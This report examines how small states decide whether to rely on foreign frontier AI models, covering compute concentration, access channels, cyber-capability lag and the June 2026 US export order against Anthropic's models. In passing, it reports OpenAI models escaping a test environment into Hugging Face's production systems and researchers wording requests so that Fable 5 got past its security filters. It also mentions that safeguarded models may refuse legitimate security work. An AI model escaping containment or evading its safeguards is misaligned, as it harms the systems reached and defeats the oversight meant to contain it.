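# How Small States Decide Whether to Depend on Foreign Frontier AI Models

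## What choice do small states face?

A few companies, nearly all in the United States and China, make the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Other governments want these models for their tax offices, hospitals and armed forces. They can use foreign models on terms that somebody else sets, or use weaker models that they control. States have faced similar choices over satellite navigation and encryption. For AI, the choice became urgent in June 2026, when an American export order led the developer Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide, without warning the governments and businesses using them, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026).

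### Models, weights and chips

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Unlike narrow systems, such as those banks have long used to spot fraud, a single frontier model can draft a letter, write software and search a program for security flaws.

Developers train a model by running enormous quantities of text and other data through specialised chips, gradually adjusting the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Even a model well short of the frontier takes many chips to train. A consortium led by SK Telecom in South Korea used between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips for about 73 days in the main phase of training its A.X K1 model, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index kept by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Frontier developers use clusters of around 100,000 chips.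 Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that one such cluster costs three to five billion dollars and draws 130 to 180 megawatts of power.

Inference means running a trained model to get answers or work from it. A single answer needs little computing, but the costs continue for as long as people use the model. Training and inference both require compute, meaning chips and the power to run them, but their costs differ greatly. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a state could run capable models for its own government and critical infrastructure for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.

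Much then depends on who holds the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps them, and users send requests to remote machines. Other developers publish the weights, so anyone with the hardware can download, run and adapt the model. These models are called "open-weight" rather than "open-source" because the developer may still keep the training data and code private. The hardware can be a serious obstacle. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, far too many for an office computer. Adapting a model by fine-tuning is cheaper than making one, because engineers train an existing model only a little further on a smaller set of examples, such as court judgments in the national language.

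### Where the chips and the models are

CNAS reports that 90 percent of the computing power needed for frontier AI is in the United States and China. Other papers repeat this figure, but it rests on a May 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI, which placed about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance in the United States and 15 percent in China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, published in October 2026, uses customs records to put the shares at 72 percent for the United States and about 10 percent for China. These newer figures count all AI compute since 2022, including the chips that China makes itself.

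That leaves the rest of the world with nearly a fifth instead of a tenth. The difference doesn't show that other countries are catching up, because one estimate describes large clusters at a single date and the other follows chips over several years. Ownership is also more concentrated than location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, and a data centre that one of them runs in Dublin or Singapore is still under an American company's control. The United States in turn depends on a single Taiwanese firm, TSMC, which fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

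The best models come from fewer places still. On 22 November, the top fifteen models on Arena (2026), a site that ranks models by users' votes on their answers, were all made by Google, Meta or Anthropic. In mid-September, the top ten in Epoch AI's *Models*, which scores models across many benchmarks, were all closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lists differ partly because Arena's voters are judging everyday chat, but the companies at the top of both are all American. Chinese developers are strong just below the top, in cheap and open-weight models. Arena describes MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, as offering "near-frontier performance at 1/10th the price".

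### Who counts as a small state

In this report, a small state is one that has no frontier AI developer under its own jurisdiction and lacks the means to create one alone, however many people live there. Population is a poor guide to dependence on AI, though it is what diplomats usually mean when they call a state small. RSIS's *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025), from a school of international studies in Singapore, applies the word to Singapore, Switzerland, Finland, Ireland and Estonia, among others.

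Indonesia is the clearest example of how a large population does not guarantee AI capacity. It has more than 280 million people and a big digital economy, but gaps in skills and literacy limit how much AI it can absorb, according to Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026). The paper also reproduces the 2024 Global AI Index, which ranks 83 countries by AI capacity. Singapore is third, one place above the United Kingdom, while Thailand is 43rd and Vietnam is 58th, though both have many times Singapore's population. Singapore is very good at hosting and using AI, but it has no frontier developer, so it still depends on foreign frontier models.

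Middle powers are the larger states of this kind, with enough industry, money or diplomatic weight to bargain. Chatham House defines them as countries that cannot compete with the United States and China but still aim to influence how AI develops and who governs it. Some countries are hard to classify. France is home to Mistral, which develops general-purpose models but has none in Arena's top fifteen. DeepMind was founded in Britain but has been American-owned since 2014, when Google bought it for around $500 million.

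### How a government gets a model

Six channels are in use, and a government may well use several at once, sometimes without any single office knowing about all of them.

| Channel | What the government gets | Who can change or end it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff subscriptions | Officials log in to a chat service for a fee per person | The developer, which sets the price, the terms and the model behind the screen; the developer's home government |
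| Paid programming interface (API) | The government's own software sends requests to the developer's machines and pays by use | The developer, which can also retire the version that the software relies on; its home government |
| Cloud company | The same closed model, through an account with a firm such as Amazon or Microsoft | The cloud company, the developer, and the home government of each |
| National agreement with a developer | Negotiated prices, capacity or local hosting for a whole administration or country | Either party, as the contract allows; the producer state, whatever the contract allows |
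| Restricted programme | Use of a model that is not on general sale | The developer, which picks the partners; the producer state, which may have to approve them |
| Downloaded weights | A copy that runs on machines the state owns or rents | Nobody can recall the copy; the developer can withhold later versions, and the owner of rented machines can switch them off |

Woodward and Rogoyski observe that almost every state outside the two producers gets its frontier models through programming interfaces and clouds. In June 2026, customers of the major clouds lost Anthropic's models at the same moment as everyone else, because the legal duty fell on the developer. A cloud contract gave them no extra protection, though it can look safer because the cloud company is large, familiar and often already under contract. Buying one model through two clouds therefore protects a state only if one of the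 clouds fails.

Storing data in the cloud carries a separate risk, because the American Cloud Act can apply to data outside the United States if it is on servers that American companies own, as Liu points out in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (2026). A developer's business failure could also interrupt access to its models. Woodward and Rogoyski consider the frontier developers commercially fragile because these companies borrow far more than they earn. They think a buyer would probably rescue a failing developer, though prices might change and progress might slow.

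National agreements and restricted programmes give a state more than an ordinary customer gets, but they also involve the producer state's government. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its technology cooperation with China as part of its partnership with the United States. Access to Mythos, the more specialised of the two Anthropic models, came to depend on a list of trusted partners that the US Commerce Department exempted from its order. Reports cited by Woodward and Rogoyski indicate that other leading developers have since agreed to let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems. A foreign ministry seeking the strongest models may therefore find that it has to negotiate with US officials and that the company's sales team can promise little.

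Downloaded weights are the exception, since no foreign order can cut off a copy already on a ministry's own disks. This protection applies only if the ministry also runs the model on its own machines. If it uses an open-weight model through a foreign company's interface, it depends on that company as it would for any other service. Even a ministry that owns its machines may depend on foreign chips. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 percent of the government-backed infrastructure projects that CNAS tracks, and a national data centre built to avoid American clouds mostly moves the dependence to another layer of American technology. This dependence is less immediate, however, because chips keep working after they are delivered, whereas a subscription can be cut off overnight.

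### Four options

Governments discuss this as sovereign AI, the aim of national control over some or all of the chips, data, models and services that AI needs. CNAS counts a project as sovereign if a government backs it with material public investment in domestic compute, models or data and explicitly ties it to national strategic interests. Chatham House defines sovereign AI as a country's ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its interests. Both definitions are loose enough that a government can run an American model on American chips and call the result sovereign, and many do. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 sovereign AI projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, though two in five of those countries were backing only one.

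Behind the label are four options, which most governments mix.

The simplest choice is to import the best models and concentrate on using them well. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, argues that for countries not already at the technological frontier, rapid adoption can matter more than sovereignty. A tax office that adopts a foreign model this year may gain more than one that waits five years for a domestic model. The argument is strongest where suddenly losing the model would be only an inconvenience, and it weakens as staff forget how to do the work without it.

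A state can instead build a national model from scratch. More countries are trying this, partly because they fear losing access to foreign models, and such models now make up about 40 percent of the model projects in the index. CNAS finds that all of them lag far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion weights, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3.

Running open-weight models is cheaper and far less ambitious. The state takes a model that someone else has paid to train, runs it on machines it controls and, if necessary, fine-tunes it. Woodward and Rogoyski put the indicative cost of fine-tuning in the single-digit millions of dollars per model. Of the 25 projects in the index that disclose which model they started from, 14 used Meta's Llama family. Chatham House considers dependence on foreign open models significantly better than dependence on foreign proprietary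 ones, but acknowledges that it is still dependence.

The remaining option is to pool resources with other states, whether money, chips, data or bargaining power. The University of Cape Town is setting up a shared computing facility with an infrastructure grant of about $4.2 million, and aims to serve 300 researchers at five or more African institutions by its third year. On a much larger scale, the European Union plans four or five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 processors each. Liu proposes that states pool their positions in the supply chain. In Liu's view, small coalitions of trusted partners, each strong in a different component, could deter pressure that no member could resist alone. Liu's proposal is so far mainly a research programme, with few results.

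In *AI and sovereignty* (2026), the economist Tera Allas suggests that countries should start by asking in which parts of the technology, and for which uses, sovereignty is worth paying for, rather than whether to be sovereign. Allas also argues that substitutes are more common than people think, citing a McKinsey estimate that other supplier countries exist for three-quarters of concentrated trade. This argument is of little help with the very best models, because so few countries make them, but it holds for the many government tasks that don't need them.

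### One government, two uses

Translating confidential documents suits a model run in-house, because the text should not leave the building, the task changes slowly, and staff can check the output against the original. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus, a model that Switzerland trained from scratch, for this kind of work. CNAS reports that the result translated confidential documents better than Meta's Llama Scout. Llama 4 Scout ranked 270th of 427 models in Arena's November ranking for everyday chat, so the comparison does not show how much better a frontier model would have translated. But the canton only needed a good enough translation from a system it could trust with the text. A ministry with similar documents might still sensibly use a foreign service for its public web pages, since they contain nothing secret and a day's interruption would do little harm.

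A cyber-defence team in the same government has a harder problem, because it has to keep up with its opponents. Much of its routine work does not need a frontier model: Woodward and Rogoyski list sorting logs, writing detection rules, ranking patches and reviewing code. A model on the team's own servers can do that work, even if foreign supply stops. Finding unknown flaws before an attacker does is harder to do without a frontier model. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing institutes gave Kimi K3 a set of 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, a widely used browser component, and asked it to build working attacks. It never managed to run code of its choice on the target, which is the most severe outcome. The most capable closed models did so for about twenty of the 41, though the testers had switched off safeguards that ordinary customers would face.

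So the team has good reason to pay for a frontier model for searching for flaws and to keep the local model for the rest of its work. But using a closed model this way means sending a foreign company the state's source code and, in effect, a list of its weak points. A foreign government may also control who gets the answers when the team needs them most.

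## How much does a state lose by using a model that is not the best?

Ticino's translators would probably gain little from a better model, while a cyber-defence team might gain a great deal. This gain is called the frontier premium, the difference in usefulness between the best models and open-weight or other cheap ones. It is hard to measure directly, so researchers often measure the lag, which is how long one model trails another. Even a lag of a few months can matter if the ability a team needs first appeared during those months.

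### The case for the best models

*Import Imperatives*, by Anton Leicht, who studies the political economy of AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes the fullest argument for paying the premium for the best models. Leicht expects AI to make competition so close that small differences between models could decide who wins, whether the competitors are firms, governments or armies. Leicht concedes that good AI might be enough if countries only wanted to improve on their own past performance, just as few employers need the most talented person available in every job.

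Firms with weaker AI may lose business to foreign rivals with stronger AI. Leicht's examples are high-frequency trading, where firms spend heavily to save microseconds, and AI development itself, where companies treat small advantages as decisive. These markets are unusual because they reward a slight lead so heavily. A furniture exporter also competes on wages, materials and delivery times, and a slightly better model may not change who gets the order. The argument is therefore more convincing for software and finance than for a whole economy. Leicht is also cautious, writing that the gap "may translate directly into competitive disadvantage".

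Leicht's main worry for governments is that companies and citizens can use AI to produce far more regulatory filings, legal challenges and public comments, and that an office without matching tools could fall hopelessly behind. A planning office that receives ten times as many objections mostly has to sort them, find duplicates and check them against the rules. A cheap model that it can run on every document may serve it better than an expensive one that it has to ration. The government also sets the procedure, so it can charge for filings or limit their length. Model quality matters more when a company's lawyers use the strongest model to look for a weakness in a tax ruling and the ministry has to answer them. Leicht gives no measurements for either situation.

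The security argument is that attackers will get near-leading models by stealing them, bypassing their safeguards or downloading open-weight ones. A country with weaker AI than its adversaries would then be at a disadvantage that Leicht considers unacceptable. This premise is the easiest of the three to test, at least for cyberattacks, because government institutes have measured what different models can do.

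### How far behind are the alternatives?

Leicht says open-weight models are usually a generation behind the frontier. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, measured the lag in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It matched each open-weight model with the closed model that performed about as well, then counted the months between their releases.

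AISI tested models on 70 short security tasks, ranging from some that a data analyst might manage to others meant for specialists with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier. On longer exercises in simulated networks, GLM-5.2 trailed by nearly seven months. AISI therefore estimates an overall lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

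The estimate covers only cyber skills. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 had caught up with the frontier from before those jumps. AISI warns that its figures do not predict whether open-weight models will make similar jumps.

UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran two tests on Kimi K3 for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The first was ExploitBench, a set of 41 browser vulnerabilities on which Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe outcome. On the benchmark's broader score, which also measures progress towards that outcome, Kimi K3 reached 32 percent, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to ThreatCluster's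 *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, a summary of a newspaper report.

The second test was The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack on the network has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete attacks, out of 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Most capable American closed models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 for the two most reliable |
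| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not given |

The size of the lag depends on what counts as catching up. AISI reported in April that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete this network. Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July, completed it in one of ten attempts. The open-weight lag was therefore only about three months if a single success counts, but longer if the model must succeed reliably.

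Real networks are harder to attack than this one, which had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately planted route through it. Kimi K3's overall cyber rating is also uncertain because it rests on ExploitBench alone. Safeguards matter as much to a state choosing what to buy. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. But a ministry that buys a closed American model gets it with the safeguards that the institutes had switched off. The model may then refuse some legitimate security work, which would make its advantage smaller than the institutes measured.

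### The December result

AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no planted route. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's two newer models succeeded in every completed run without human help.

In AISI's cyber test, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of the runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

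The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. The result therefore doesn't show that a member of the public could use either model to break into a well-defended ministry. It also doesn't show how far open-weight models lag behind, because AISI has not yet reported on other developers' models.

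It does show how misleading an average lag can be, because benchmark scores may rise gradually even when the ability to finish a particular job appears all at once. A state with GPT-5.6 Sol instead of GPT-6 Astra was one generation behind, with the same developer, but its model would have failed on this network every time.

### Does a defender need the attacker's model?

So far, attackers have mostly managed without the best models. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to ready-made hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. Woodward and Rogoyski likewise find that basic security failings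 still account for most successful intrusions. A small state with unpatched servers would get more protection from patching them than from subscribing to the best model.

Defenders can also do useful work with weaker models. In July 2026, several OpenAI models escaped a test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Hugging Face fended off the attack with considerable effort and the help of open-weight models. This is only one incident, but it suggests that a defender with a weaker model is not helpless.

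Leicht's premise looks stronger for the coming year. AISI treats the open-weight lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix problems before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. A state that uses only open-weight models does not get that time, because it gets each new ability on the same day as attackers. If open-weight models take four to seven months to match GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in November, attackers could have a comparable model by spring or early summer 2027.

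Good basic security may not be enough by then. Zero Energy followed many recommended practices, but the models still got in. The NCSC's response to the result, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), warns that frontier progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

Buying the best model would not be enough to secure a state's systems, however. An attacker can let a program fail a hundred times, but a hospital's technicians have to keep the hospital running while they change its systems. According to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Woodward and Rogoyski add that frontier models may already be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. A ministry that already has many unfixed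 flaws gains little from a model that finds more.

### A lag in hours of work

Cyber tests show little about how well a model would do the rest of a government's work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses a broader measure. It gives models tasks that people have also attempted and records how long the people took. A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months and that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours.

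Suppose a state's fallback follows the same curve with a fixed delay. Its horizon is then

27 hours × 2^(−lag in months ÷ 3.6).

The best model can attempt a job of more than three working days. A model six months behind can attempt one of about 8.5 hours, or a single working day, and a model twelve months behind can attempt one of about 2.7 hours, or a morning. The state could still use the older models for the three-day job, but its staff would have to break it into smaller pieces and check each one before starting the next. Much of the frontier premium on long tasks is the cost of that extra supervision.

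The calculation assumes that the lag stays constant, although AISI found that it shrank between 2025 and 2026, at least for cyber skills. It also assumes that progress continues at the same speed. If the doubling time were seven months instead of 3.6, a six-month lag would leave about 15 hours rather than 8.5. A state loses more from the same delay when AI improves quickly, so forecasts of AI progress matter even to a government that has no plans to build a model.

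The 27-hour starting figure is less certain than the growth rate. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's original analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error up to that size, the frontier model's horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The fallback model's horizon would shift in the same proportion, so it would still manage tasks about a third as long.

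Doubling a task's length does not always add the same amount of difficulty, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Above thirty minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. This matters little for the example, because a fallback model would have to be about 21 months behind for its horizon to fall to thirty minutes.

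A more serious objection is that METR's tasks are mostly software tasks with answers that a computer can check. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, which takes judgement, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models partly by rewarding correct answers, which is harder when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is right. Much of the work in a foreign ministry or a social services department is also hard to check quickly.

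Even in software, figures from everyday work are lower. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI studied its own use of coding agents. The agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks on inference systems, as Udinmwen reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). The 46 percent success rate would put the horizon at perhaps a tenth of METR's highest figure.

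Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a much larger gap in the length of tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. For September, an extrapolation from benchmark scores gave 26.7 hours. OpenAI's own estimate from real work was 133 times shorter, or about 12 minutes. Part of this gap exists because the extrapolation was too high, even compared with METR's measurements. METR's later figure of 27 hours requires only 50 percent success, and any model's horizon is shorter at 80 percent. But Naam's main point still holds, because office work is messier than a benchmark and most offices need more than a 50 percent chance of success.

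Naam also finds that horizons on real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If the same is true in government offices, they lose less from a six-month lag than the formula implies. The figures of 8.5 and 2.7 hours are best read as estimates for software teams with well-defined tasks, and as pessimistic ones for most other departments.

### Access and adoption

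If the best models do so much less in real offices than on benchmarks, a government may gain more by improving how it uses AI than by upgrading the model. Leicht and Dean Ball, who has advised the White House on AI, make a version of this argument in *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), where they say that middle powers can still compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026) go further in *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute paper. They expect states that fail to adopt AI widely to fall behind because they don't use the AI available to them to benefit the public, rather than because they lack frontier models of their own.

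Both papers reject the idea that a state has to own a frontier model, but neither recommends that it settle for using a weaker one. The Foundation for American Innovation's summary of Leicht and Ball's paper begins its list of open questions with how to guarantee access to imported frontier AI. Song and colleagues put access to frontier models first among their seven recommendations and adoption second.

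The frontier premium, the extra value of using the best model, grows as more staff use AI. Suppose, for illustration, that the best model would save a department 100 hours a week if all its staff used it, and a weaker model would save 70. If a tenth of the staff use the best model, the department saves 10 hours. If half of them use the weaker one, it saves 35. While few staff use AI, training them and connecting the model to the department's files is worth far more than a better model. Once everybody uses AI, the better model saves an extra 30 hours a week, so the department has a much stronger reason to pay for it.

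The example applies to ordinary office tasks, where each person's savings add up, but not to finding flaws in a power grid's software, where one small team with the right model may matter more than ten thousand officials with chat accounts. So Leicht's security argument can hold for that team even if adoption matters more everywhere else.

The two aims compete for money and ministers' attention, and a government can use either as an excuse to neglect the other. It can sign a prestigious agreement with a developer without changing how its offices work, or point to widespread use of a mediocre chatbot while ignoring what the best models can do.

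### Which uses can tolerate a lag?

The evidence supports a rough ranking of government work by how much a state loses when its model lags behind the best. The state loses little if the required standard stays the same and staff can check the result. It loses more if the task is long, and most if an opponent can use a better model.

| Government use | Likely cost of a six-month lag | Reason |
|---|---|---|
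| Translating, summarising and filing documents | Low | A good enough result this year will still be good enough next year |
| Answering routine questions from the public | Low | Correct, current information matters more than extra ability |
| Policy advice that depends on judgement | Low for now | Officials have to check even the best model's work closely |
| Sorting security logs and ranking patches | Low to moderate | The work is routine, but attackers change their behaviour |
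| Rewriting old government software | Moderate | A weaker model needs more supervision, though the project can often wait |
| Tax and legal disputes with large companies | Moderate to high | The other side may have a stronger model |
| Finding unknown flaws in critical systems | High | New abilities can appear suddenly, and attackers may find the flaws first |

A single department usually has work in several rows. A tax authority can answer taxpayers' questions with an old model but may still want the best one for a dispute with a multinational company.

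The sorting also changes over time, because the price of any fixed level of ability falls. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. The earlier Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28, a 45-fold difference. These figures use developers' advertised prices, so a state that runs the models on its own machines would face different costs.

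A task with a fixed standard therefore tends to move up the table. At first only a frontier model can do it, and the price limits its use to important cases. A few months later an open-weight model reaches the same standard, and eventually it becomes cheap enough to run on every file. In the METR example, a job of eight and a half hours was at the limit of what frontier models could do six months ago and is within the fallback's reach today. A department that can wait six months doesn't need to pay the premium, provided open-weight models keep improving and it has machines that can run them.

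Contests don't get easier in this way, because the opponent's model improves too. A ministry that bought the best model of 2025 for its legal disputes would now face lawyers using models from late 2026. Cyber defence is a partial exception, since a fixed flaw stays fixed whichever model the attacker uses next. Even a few weeks with a frontier model could make a state's systems safer for years, if its engineers can fix flaws as fast as the model finds them.

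## Can a foreign government cut off access?

A team that uses a frontier model to search a country's systems for flaws needs access to it until the search is done. In June 2026 the US government cut off access to two such models for every foreign user, including allies, in a single evening. It lifted the ban 18 days later.

### Eighteen days in June

Foreign access was growing just before the ban. Anthropic had announced that it would extend access to Mythos, its strongest model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, 2026). On 2 June the White House issued an executive order inviting developers to submit advanced models for government review before release. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the review was voluntary and could take up to 30 days, and the order expressly ruled out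 compulsory licences.

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 went on general sale with filters that block risky security requests. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to selected partners for defensive work. Amazon researchers then found a way to word requests so that Fable 5 identified software vulnerabilities despite its filters and, in one case, wrote code to exploit a flaw. An administration official said the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026).

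Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Until further notice, the company needed a licence to supply either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). That covered foreigners living in the United States on temporary visas, including some of Anthropic's staff. HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

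Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) is dated 12 June, although Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) puts the shutdown a day later. Anthropic's older models stayed available, so for a translation office the order meant going back to one of those. Businesses that had built Fable into their daily systems stopped mid-task, as Woodward and Rogoyski note, and security teams in allied countries lost abilities that the older models lacked.

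The outage lasted eighteen days. A supplier that promises 99.9 percent availability can be down for about nine hours a year, so this outage was roughly fifty times longer than such a promise allows.

Keir Starmer's government spent the first weekend asking Washington to exempt Britain. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* and The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* both report that there was "zero chance" of this, but they rely on the same anonymous source in the Telegraph. City AM adds that officials indicated any relief would probably apply to all countries at once. Later events fit that account, because the first exemptions went to American institutions and the ban was then lifted worldwide.

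On 26 June, two weeks after his first letter, Lutnick sent a second that let Anthropic supply Mythos 5, but not Fable 5, to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list includes more than 100 US institutions. A French engineer at an approved American company could use Mythos again, but officials in Paris could not. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Semafor also reports American concern that some of Anthropic's earlier partners, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company, were too close to China.

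OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, on the same day, but to a short list of partners instead of the public. Accounts differ on how far the government forced this. Winter-Levy and colleagues write in one place that the administration "appeared to strong-arm" OpenAI and in another that it "barred" a public release. HSF Kramer describes a request to stagger the launch. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), which quotes the developer's announcement without naming the company, the developer also described a request and called the limited release a "short-term step". None of these accounts mentions a licence letter to OpenAI, so "barred" is probably too strong. But the request came about two weeks after the government had shown what could happen to a company that refused one.

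Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that Commerce lifted all the controls on the evening of 30 June and that customers got Fable back the next day. Access was less certain for foreign partners in the Mythos programme. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it no longer needed a licence to supply them but was still coordinating with the government to expand their access.

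### Was it legal?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department decide which American goods, software and technology need a licence to go abroad. Normally the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes a list of controlled items, and exporters check whether they need a licence for a given country. BIS can also send one company a private "is-informed" letter requiring a licence for a particular export, without first publishing a rule. It has used such letters for chips, including some that Nvidia wanted to sell to China.

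Commerce relied on two powers in the June letter. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other applies when an export might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Commerce used these powers to require a licence for every country, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. When an official in Lisbon asks Fable a question, the model's weights stay on Anthropic's machines and only the answer is sent to Portugal. BIS had advised exporters in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives neither the source code nor the underlying technology. Congress was already considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote use. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that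 BIS did not yet have that power.

The order covered foreigners inside the United States through a rule on "deemed exports", which treats revealing controlled technology to a foreign national in Boston as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a chat answer reveals no such technology, because the user never sees the weights, design or source code.

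Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. The Harvard essay argues that this possibility should not be enough to make a model an export. The export rules do not treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a deemed export, even though an engineer can laboriously work out the source code from it.

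In a *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), published by Representative Liccardo's office, members of Congress also asked whether Commerce had carried out the consultation and given the public notice that the Act requires before it controls an emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

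These doubts give a small state little protection. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, but its case was still pending when Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Anthropic, the company with the strongest standing to sue, negotiated instead. Even if a court ruled clearly that remote use is not an export, Congress could change the law. The government may not need a legal power at all if a developer will limit a release when asked, as OpenAI did.

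### An earlier plan with three tiers

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration tried to ration other countries' access to frontier AI through a published rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule sorted countries into three tiers, which Woodward and Rogoyski describe, and put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time.

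| | Diffusion Framework, January 2025 | Letter to Anthropic, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it controlled | Advanced chips, and the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Any supply of two named models, including use over the internet |
| Eighteen close allies | Preferential access | Licence needed |
| Countries under a US arms embargo | Near-total restriction | Licence needed |
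| Everyone else | Caps on imported computing power | Licence needed |
| How governments found out | A published rule, with its main duties delayed | A private letter to one company, with immediate effect |
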